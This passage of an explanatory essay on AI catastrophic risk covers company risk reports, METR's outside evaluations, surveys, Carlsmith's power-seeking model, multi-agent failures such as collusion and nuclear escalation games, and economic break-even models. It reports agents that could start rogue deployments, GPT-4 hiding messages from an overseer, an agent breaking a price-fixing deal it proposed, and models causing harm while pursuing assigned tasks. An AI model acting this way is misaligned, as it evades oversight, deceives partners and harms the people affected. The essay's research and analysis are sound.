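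Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also quotes the company as less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer register increases in capability.

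Mowshowitz accepts several of the claims for present models but rejects the inference that models are safe in general because eight pathways to harm have been addressed. Anthropic chose the pathways and then explained how it had dealt with each, so its success is little evidence of safety against a threat that nobody listed. He also points out that the company failed to notice that a long series of tests had open internet access, which weakens its assurance that it would notice something worse. His objection that the analysis concentrates on intentional harm seems especially strong after the summer's incidents, in which the models did damage while pursuing their assigned tasks.

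Outside evaluators have begun to check such claims. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) concluded that these agents could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment, in which they run without the company's knowledge or permission. A METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic to test its monitors, and METR judged that the models of the time would find it very hard to disable or fool them. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, a different risk from misaligned actions. Outside reviewers can therefore disagree with the companies publicly, although they depend on them for access.

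### Surveys and forecasting panels

Another approach is to ask people for their estimates. In the best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Some respondents were asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and their median answer was 5 percent. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

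The question's wording affected the answers more than it should have. Another group was asked only about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, and its median was higher, at 10 percent, even though a narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one that contains it. Respondents probably chose a round number that felt right, and the mention of loss of control probably led them to choose a higher one. Only about 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part, and publishing papers on AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on the world.

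The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on this with a forecasting tournament in 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. The medians for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period were about 2 percent and 12 percent. The participants exchanged arguments for months, but this barely narrowed the gap between the two groups.

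The institute then ran a smaller project with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. After eight weeks of discussion, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. More time with the same evidence didn't produce agreement, which suggests that the groups differ in their general expectations about how the world changes.

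Some of the tournament's questions have since been answered, which gives some evidence about the forecasters' accuracy. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts had given 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated the pace of AI progress, the superforecasters more badly. Their low estimates of extinction may depend on the same mistake, though a person can be wrong about the speed of progress and right about its dangers. All of these surveys also predate the agents and incidents of 2026, so respondents hadn't seen much of the relevant evidence.

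### From a scenario to a number

A quantitative risk model breaks a catastrophe into steps and estimates the probability of each. In an influential example, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimates how likely misaligned AI systems are to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

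| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and have advanced skills | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building aligned ones is much harder than building misaligned ones that still seem attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the misaligned systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
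| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore estimated the risk at about 5 percent, and later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. The 5 percent figure is very sensitive to its inputs. Lowering every probability by 20 percentage points gives about 0.4 percent, and raising every one by 20 points, capped at 100 percent, gives 26 percent. Few people could be confident that any of these inputs was right to within 20 points. Other researchers who reviewed the argument and supplied their own probabilities got results from below 0.001 percent to above 70 percent.

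Splitting a scenario into steps can also bias the answer downward. People are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100 percent, and six cautious answers of 70 percent multiply to 12 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The product also covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's steps leave out, for instance, a war that begins when AI systems acting for rival states threaten each other. Including such routes would raise the total.

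The model is more useful for locating disagreements than for its 5 percent estimate. Two people whose totals differ a hundredfold can compare their estimates for each step and may find that most of the gap comes from the third, the difficulty of alignment. They can then ask what evidence would change that estimate. Some steps also get easier to judge with time. In 2026 hardly anyone would put the second step as low as 80 percent, since companies are already building agents that plan and act on their own.

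### Whether a rough number is better than none

People who defend numerical estimates point out that every decision implies one. If a company drops a review that costs $2 per action and would have caught half of all billion-dollar disasters, it is acting as if the chance of such a disaster were below 1 in 250 million per action, leaving smaller accidents aside. Writing the estimate down lets other people challenge it.

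Verbal ratings hide this kind of disagreement. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Similarly, a reader can tell that Anthropic's concern rose between February and August, but not whether its "low" rating means 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and the right decision could easily differ between the two.

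Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the opposing case in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a bad estimate can do more harm than admitting ignorance. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics. Extinction by AI has neither a record of similar events nor an accepted theory, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts companies or citizens based on such estimates can't justify the decision to people who judge differently.

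A good forecasting record doesn't solve the problem, because it is weakest as evidence of accuracy when the events being forecast are unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives 1 percent to events that happen 0.1 percent of the time. By the 3/*n* rule, about 300 such questions would have to resolve, with none of the events happening, before anyone could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 percent. Very few forecasters have answered that many questions about rare events. If extinction happened, nobody would be alive to judge that a forecast of 1 percent had been too low.

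Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimates can't support fine distinctions. If a policy would be acceptable at a 1 percent risk of catastrophe but reckless at 5 percent, the decision can't rest on a survey median and needs a rule that works with unreliable probabilities. The estimates are a safer basis for coarser conclusions. In the smaller forecasting project, even the sceptics' median was above 1 in 1,000. Someone who wants to deploy the most capable systems because they think the risk is below one in a million would have to explain why people chosen for their scepticism put it more than a thousand times higher.

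## What does conflict between AI systems add to the risk?

Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate leaves out the harm that AI systems can cause by interacting, even when each does what its owner wants. An agent that sets sensible prices when it is the only one in a market may drive prices up when it competes with another, and two military systems that each respond proportionately to threats could escalate into war. Testing one system alone won't reveal this danger, because it depends on how the other system responds.

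### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts failures among AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete.

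Hammond and colleagues used simulated driving to show how AI systems can fail to coordinate. They trained one GPT-3.5 model to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as American drivers do, and another to move left, following an Indian convention. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, even though each model followed its own rule correctly. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Such failures will probably become rarer as agents get better at communicating, except when they must act in a split second.

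Better communication doesn't remove conflict, because an agent may have good reason to hide what it knows. Suppose a seller's agent offers a machine that its owner values at $40. The buyer values it at either $100 or $60, with equal probability, and the seller's agent can't tell which. Asking just under $60 guarantees a sale and a gain of about $20. Asking just under $100 gains about $60 half the time, or $30 on average, so the agent asks for the higher price. If the buyer values the machine at $60, there is no sale, even though any price between $40 and $60 would have left both sides better off. A more capable agent would ask for the same price. When two states bargain, this kind of failure might mean war.

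Some of the evidence for collusion comes from real markets. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Assad and others that found margins rose 28 percent in markets with two sellers. A station that cuts its price gains customers only until its rival matches the cut, so it has little reason to cut if the rival's algorithm will match it within minutes.

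Collusion could also weaken the monitoring that AI companies rely on, in which one model watches another. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 managed 26 percent of the time to pass hidden messages to another model without an equally capable overseer detecting them.

### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and most prices recovered within the hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

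High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were among the first buyers. As other buyers withdrew, the programs began passing the same contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that these traders traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The fund's algorithm counted all of this trading as volume, so its 9 percent rule required it to sell about 2,400 more contracts, even though hardly anyone new was buying.

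The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the futures soon began to recover. But the disruption had already spread to individual shares and funds, where more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from those a few minutes earlier. Chilton (2010), then a commissioner of one of the regulators, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit".

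Kirilenko and colleagues examined every trade in these futures on that day and the three days before. The relationship between the high-frequency traders' buying and the price didn't change during the crash, so a review of their programs on May 5 would probably have found nothing unusual. The fund's algorithm was more obviously faulty because it ignored price. The fund had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that accounted for price and time. But the damage also depended on how much the rest of the market could absorb, which no single firm could have learned by testing its own software. The high-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, less than a tenth of what the fund was selling.

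### A thousand agents with the same flaw

Agents that never interact can still fail together if they share a flaw. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

If every failure instead comes from one shared flaw, either all the agents fail that day or none do.

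| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | About 1 in 40 quadrillion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 1 in 10^4000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A shared flaw may cause more expected harm than independent failures, even though the expected number of failures is the same. Suppose staff can repair a single failure for $1,000, but ten or more at once overwhelm them and cost $1 billion in total. On average, independent failures would then cost about $100 a day and the shared flaw $100,000 a day.

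A shared flaw also gives less warning. If the agents failed independently, the company would see a failure about every ten days and could learn from it. The shared flaw would stay hidden for 27 years on average and then disable every agent on the same day.

Real agents fall somewhere in between. If a tenth of each agent's risk came from a shared flaw and the rest were independent, there would still be a 1 in 100,000 chance each day that all 1,000 failed together. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models, because few companies can afford to build the most capable ones, and those companies train them on overlapping data. Agents can also pass faults to each other. In a simulation by Gu and others, described by Hammond and colleagues, one manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. If the number of affected agents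 doubled at each step, it would reach a million in about 20 steps.

Using a variety of models reduces the risk of a shared failure, but it can make miscoordination more likely, as in the driving experiment.

### Experiments on prices

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had agents based on the DeepSeek-R1 model set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. Two agents that both aimed for long-run profit set prices 22 percent above the competitive level, and gave avoiding a price war as a reason. Differences between the agents weakened the effect. The increase was 10 percent when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and 7 percent when one had less access to data on its competitor's prices. Three agents aiming for long-run profit raised prices by 36 percent, but four raised them by only 11 percent and five by only 3 percent.

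How a company sets up an agent can matter as much as the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets in which the cheapest seller wins every customer. Agents that read the full record of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that read a summary and updated a set of probabilities over possible prices every 25 rounds moved toward competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves. Bichler and colleagues conclude that a regulator who examines only the model and its prompt could miss what determines the price.

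Agents that can write to each other may make explicit deals and break them. In July 2026 the testing company Andon Labs had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines in a simulation. In TechCrunch's account, quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed. According to TechFeed, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. One round can't show how often agents would break such deals, but price-fixing recurs in such tests. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

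### Experiments on nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Over 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

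Deadlines made GPT-5.2 far more aggressive. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne also built accidents into the games, which occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one without the opponent knowing it was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times after an accident raised an already extreme choice to the highest level of escalation.

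Models look much less warlike when they answer one question at a time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, with variations, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers. They rarely chose actual use. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it most often, at 1.9 percent.

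Some of the gap between the two studies comes from repetition. A 1.9 percent chance on each turn adds up to about 26 percent over 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's games. The rest may come from having an opponent that also escalates, or from differences in the models and scenarios. A test with only one question per model would miss the effects of repetition and of an escalating opponent.

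We can't estimate from either study how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. Payne's games ended in victory or defeat, which may have encouraged the models to treat them as contests, and no real lives were at stake. Jensen and colleagues also got unstable answers. When they asked the same escalation question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of prompts.

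The pricing results probably apply better to real markets, since the simulated task is close to the real one and the German petrol data support them. But real markets often have more sellers and more varied software, both of which reduced collusion in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues.

### Delegating decisions for speed

People could prevent some of these failures by approving each important action, but an owner who waits for approval may lose to a rival who doesn't. Suppose two hostile states are each deciding whether to let machines respond to an attack without a person's approval. Let *a* be what a state gains by being faster than its rival, which is also what the rival loses. Let *r* be the expected harm to each state from accidents caused by one state's decision to delegate. If only one state delegates, it gains *a* − *r* and the other loses *a* + *r*. If both delegate, neither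 is faster, and each loses 2*r*.

Suppose *a* is 15, and each state's delegation adds a 1 percent chance of an accidental war in which each side loses 1,000, so *r* is 10. A state whose rival keeps human approval gains 5 by delegating. If the rival has already delegated, the state loses 25 by keeping human approval and 20 by delegating too. Delegating is better by 5 whatever the rival does, but if both states delegate, each ends up 20 worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and here it arises whenever *a* is larger than *r*. AI developers competing to build stronger models face similar pressure.

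If *r* is larger than *a*, neither state wants to delegate. That may help explain why, by Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have pledged to leave any decision to launch a nuclear weapon to people. But machines may still prepare the assessments and options those people see, and a rival can't easily check whether people have time to question them. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it instead.

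A state may also delegate decisions to AI systems to make its threats more believable. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were incapacitated. An enemy has more reason to believe a threat that nobody can call off, but this also means that nobody can stop retaliation triggered by a false alarm.

### Whether agents could make peace better than people

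AI agents might also prevent conflicts that people would have failed to avoid. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents could search through more possible deals, act as mediators, and monitor whether each side keeps its word. Agents might also prove things that people can only assert. In the example of the machine for sale, an agent that could prove the buyer valued the machine at only $60 would get a price both sides could accept. An agent might also inspect the seller's records and then prove it had erased what it read. Most of these methods remain theoretical.

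Some current models usually reach agreement when they negotiate. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), five agents bargained over five issues for up to 15 rounds, and two of the six models tested had baseline agreement rates above 94 percent. But models that didn't reason before answering often accepted deals worse than walking away, so a high agreement rate doesn't mean an agent has served its owner well. Models have done worse at sharing resources. Piatti and colleagues (2024) asked 15 models to manage fisheries, pastures and pollution in groups, and even the best model avoided collapse only 54 percent of the time.

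Skill at making agreements can also cause harm. It would help rival sellers form a cartel, and an agent that can commit to keeping a promise can usually commit to carrying out a threat. The case for AI negotiators is therefore strongest where an agreement wouldn't hurt anyone outside it and each side can check that the other is complying.

### What testing one model at a time leaves out

A developer can measure how often its own model exceeds its permissions, but the result doesn't show how the model would behave against a rival's agent, or how many other agents would fail at the same time. Testing combinations of agents would help, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten models with five set-ups each make 50 kinds of agent and 1,275 pairs, including each agent paired with a copy of itself. Testing pairs wouldn't be enough, since prices in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues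 rose with a third seller and fell with a fourth.

Some protection therefore has to come from whoever operates the platform where the agents interact. The exchange's five-second pause in 2010 worked without anyone having to understand each trader's program, and a payment network or online marketplace could impose similar pauses on AI agents. Rival militaries have no such operator, so they would have to agree on a pause in advance and trust each other to observe it.

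## How much risk of catastrophe would the expected benefits justify?

People who agree on the probability of an existential catastrophe could still disagree about whether the benefits of advanced AI are worth the risk. Two of the best-known attempts to calculate a break-even point are Stanford economist Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) and philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Depending on the assumptions, the highest risk worth taking ranges from zero to anything short of certain extinction. The arithmetic is simple enough to show which assumptions raise or lower the answer.

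### Trading growth against extinction

Jones imagines an AI system that people can run for as many years as they like and then switch off for good. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and the system has a probability *δ* of killing everyone each year. Jones works through the numbers in an earlier version of the paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023).

One more year of running the AI makes people richer by *g* in every later year, but it also carries a probability *δ* of losing all those years. To compare the two, we need the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones takes an American life to be worth about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so the ratio, *v*, is about 6. The expected loss from another year of AI is then *δv* and the gain is *g*. People should keep the AI running while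 the loss is smaller than the gain, and stop when

$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}.$$

Suppose growth is 10 percent a year and the extinction risk is 1 percent a year, a figure that Jones admits is made up. The right-hand side is then 10. Since *v* starts at 6, people should switch the AI on. As they get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them compared with staying alive, so *v* rises, and they should switch the AI off when *v* reaches 10.

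How soon that happens depends on their risk aversion, *γ*, which measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar loses half its value if *γ* is 1 (log utility) and three-quarters if *γ* is 2. With log utility, *v* rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold before *v* reaches 10. This takes 40 years, and the total risk is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or 33 percent. With *γ* = 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption relative to today. It reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when people are only 57 percent richer and the total risk is 4 percent.

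If the extinction risk is 2 percent a year, *g*/*δ* is 5. That is below 6, so nobody should switch the AI on, whatever their risk aversion. Risk aversion determines how long to run the AI, but whether to start depends only on whether the annual risk is below *g*/6, which is about 1.7 percent here. With log utility, doubling the annual risk from 1 to 2 percent changes the best policy from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to never switching the AI on, and no current method can estimate the annual risk to within a factor of two.

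In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones calls the one-in-three result surprising and cautions that none of his results are prescriptive. The simple model also exaggerates the case for AI because it has no growth once the AI is off. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. In one version, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15, and in another, the best choice was never to start it.

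### The ceiling on what wealth can add

The 33 percent and 4 percent answers differ because they rest on different assumptions about how much extra consumption adds to the utility of people who are already very rich. Jones sets the utility of death at zero and the utility of an average American's life today at 6. With log utility, someone with 55 times as much consumption has a utility of 10, and there is no upper limit. With *γ* = 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, so doubling consumption raises it to 6.5 and a 55-fold increase raises it to 6.98. This function is bounded, meaning that utility cannot exceed 7 however much consumption grows.

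With this bounded function, infinite wealth makes life only a sixth better than it is now, so a one-time gamble for it is worth taking only if the chance of death is below 1 − 6/7, or about 14 percent. With log utility, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite wealth. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and points out that much of economics assumes *γ* is above 1.

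Growiec and Prettner (2025) report in *The Economics of p(doom)* that most estimates of people's risk aversion are above 1. But researchers infer those estimates from ordinary choices, such as how much people save. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that nobody knows whether the same number describes humanity's attitude to its own extinction.

### Why longer lives matter more than wealth

In a second model, Jones replaces the annual risk with a single gamble. Launching the AI either kills everyone at once or permanently improves the world. Without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With a discount rate of 1 percent (after allowing for births) and *γ* = 2, the total welfare of the future is

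$$U = \frac{7}{0.01 + m} - \frac{1}{0.01 + m + g},$$

where *m* is the annual death rate. The first term is what the future would be worth if everyone already had unlimited wealth. The second term is what people lose by having less than that.

Without AI, *U* is 350 − 25 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10 percent, the second term shrinks to about 8.3 and *U* rises to 341.7. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival times 341.7 is more than 325, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

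| What AI brings if it goes well | Welfare | Highest one-time risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| Infinite wealth at once | 350.0 | 7.1% |
| Half the death rate, ordinary 2% growth | 438.1 | 26% |
| Half the death rate and 10% growth | 458.0 | 29% |

Jones doesn't report the case of longer lives without faster growth, but the formula gives 26 percent. Halving the death rate is therefore worth far more than infinite wealth, because extra wealth can only shrink the second term, which starts at 25 out of 350. Longer lives increase the first term, which has no ceiling in this model. Jones describes reductions in mortality as in the same units as extinction risk, since both are measured in life gained or lost.

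The 29 percent figure reflects both longer lives for people alive today and a larger future population. The model keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and each additional person adds to the total. The cut-off should be lower for anyone who doubts that creating more people is a benefit.

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5 percent. This is almost exactly the model's cut-off if AI only raises growth, and far below the cut-off if AI also lengthens lives. Someone who accepts the 5 percent estimate would therefore need to know whether AI will greatly reduce mortality before they could use the model to decide whether to accept the risk.

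The cut-off also depends on the initial value placed on a life. Growiec and Prettner do a similar calculation with no gains in longevity and get much lower cut-offs at higher levels of risk aversion. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, their cut-off at *γ* = 2 is about 0.001 percent, compared with Jones's 4.9 percent.

Most of this gap comes from different assumptions about the value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, and their results correspond to starting consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum. At *γ* = 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $2 billion for an average American. If we keep their growth and discount rates but value a year of life at 6 years of consumption, as Jones does, the cut-offs are much higher.

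| Risk aversion | Growiec and Prettner's cut-off | Cut-off with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Higher risk aversion lowers the cut-off in both columns. But 0.001 percent is hard to defend as a policy limit, because no government or individual pays close to $2 billion to save a year of life.

### Bostrom's 97 percent

Bostrom first measures outcomes in years of life, counting only people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) isn't safe for them either. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient.

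He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, and live for another 1,400 years on average. Suppose the only choices are to launch now, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, or never to launch. Launching raises life expectancy if

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40, \qquad x < 1 - \frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%.$$

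If success would extend life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the cut-off is 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

This calculation values the thousandth extra year as highly as the first. Bostrom says few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even with a small bonus for playing. In later models he therefore gives each extra year less value than the one before, using a curvature of 0.26 from health economics, and discounts future years by 3 percent. Each change can be applied separately to the go/no-go choice.

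| How extra years count | Cut-off if life expectancy rises to 1,400 years | Cut-off if it rises to 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| All equally | 97% | 33% |
| With diminishing value | 93% | 26% |
| Discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 15% |

Discounting makes the bigger difference. At an annual discount rate of 3 percent, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of life today, compared with 18 for a life expectancy of 40. That gain would justify a risk of catastrophe of up to 44 percent, or up to 72 percent if life after superintelligence were also twice as good.

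A less obvious assumption is that the launch will certainly cure ageing if it doesn't kill everyone. If the chance of a cure in that case is only 10 percent, and people otherwise live as long as they would have without the launch, the cut-off without discounting falls from 97 to 77 percent. With a 1 percent chance, the cut-off falls to 25 percent.

The cut-off also depends on what would happen if superintelligence were never launched. Ordinary medical research, or AI built only for medicine, might find the same treatments later. If half of the people alive today would live long enough to benefit, average life expectancy without superintelligence would be 720 years and the cut-off would be 49 percent. Bostrom also models delaying a launch to make it safer, and finds that this is often better than launching at once.

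Both authors give the worst outcome a value of zero. If advanced AI could leave people in conditions worse than death, all of these cut-offs would be lower. Bostrom's calculation uses the risk of human extinction, and he notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. The tolerable probability of misalignment could therefore be higher than the tolerable probability of extinction.

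### Is 97 percent a recommendation?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today, and mostly only their well-being. Many of those people also care about things besides their own well-being, including whether humanity continues after them. Häggström expects most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but probably few people would name a risk close to 97 percent. He also criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

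Bostrom has replied to critics that the go/no-go model shows only that, under its stated assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97 percent, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The model leaves out fairness and the diminishing value of extra years. In a preface to the online version, he adds that other important factors must be considered before deciding which timeline is best overall.

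Häggström anticipated this kind of defence and calls it a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone argues for a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The criticism has some merit, because Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy but also writes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. That conclusion follows only for someone who cares solely about how long and how well existing people live.

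Bostrom's paper shows how much this leaves out in a footnote, which says the risk could also stand for the expected share of the population killed. By that test, a launch certain to kill 96 percent of people would be worthwhile if the survivors lived for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Most people would regard this as mass murder. Bostrom answers that killing a random share of the population would leave people far more unequal and may differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead. But a 96 percent chance of extinction is worse in one way, since it would probably leave nobody to have children or rebuild.

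### People who haven't been born

Suppose humanity would otherwise last another 100,000 years, with 8 billion people alive at any time. That adds up to 800 trillion years of life. If superintelligence raised the life expectancy of people alive today from 40 to 1,400 years, they would gain about 11 trillion years. If future people's lives would be the same with or without it, and their years count equally, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97 percent to about 1.3 percent.

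Now suppose that future people could live for 1,400 years instead of 73, but only if humanity launched superintelligence, and that the number of births stayed the same. The cut-off rises again to about 95 percent. Jones finds the same reversal. With infinite wealth, *γ* = 2 and much less discounting, his cut-off is 3 percent if the death rate stays the same and 91 percent if AI halves it. Caring about future people therefore favours caution if they could get the same benefits later at a lower risk, but not if this gamble is humanity's only way to get them.

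Discounting can give the lives of future people almost no weight. With 30 percent growth, a 3 percent discount rate and *γ* = 1.5, Growiec and Prettner find that it would be worth launching an AI that was certain to cause human extinction, as long as extinction came at least 196 years later. At that discount rate, a year of life 196 years from now counts for about 0.3 percent as much as one today. A 3 percent rate may be reasonable for someone planning their own savings, but it is much harder to justify when the people who would die have no part in the decision.

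Giving future people full weight also has consequences that many would reject. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, point out that one prominent argument for giving them this weight would require humanity to reduce existential risk even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices. They conclude that democratic governments can't base their policy on that argument. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

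Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reasons that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI's existential risk is justified even if future generations count for nothing. People who disagree about how much future generations matter can therefore still agree that a developer shouldn't accept a risk it could cheaply reduce.

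### One extinction or many separate deaths

In Jones's models, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that this could justify lower cut-offs for acceptable risk.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives one reason for the difference. Suppose that in a given year each person has a 1 percent chance of dying from ordinary causes, and humanity has a separate 1 percent chance of extinction. Someone who cares only about their own life would discount next year by about 2 percent, since either event would kill them. Someone who cares equally about later members of their family, and whose family stays the same size, would discount it by only 1 percent, because births make up for ordinary deaths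 but not for extinction.

A higher risk of extinction gives people less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. Humanity can expect to last about 100 more years if the risk is 1 percent every year, and about 1,000 if it is 0.1 percent. A gamble on AI therefore puts about ten times as many expected years at stake in the safer world. This argument can justify recklessness in a dangerous world, but only if the danger is permanent. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people expect to reduce the risk, because these would also give them a longer future to invest in.

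### Rich and poor, old and young

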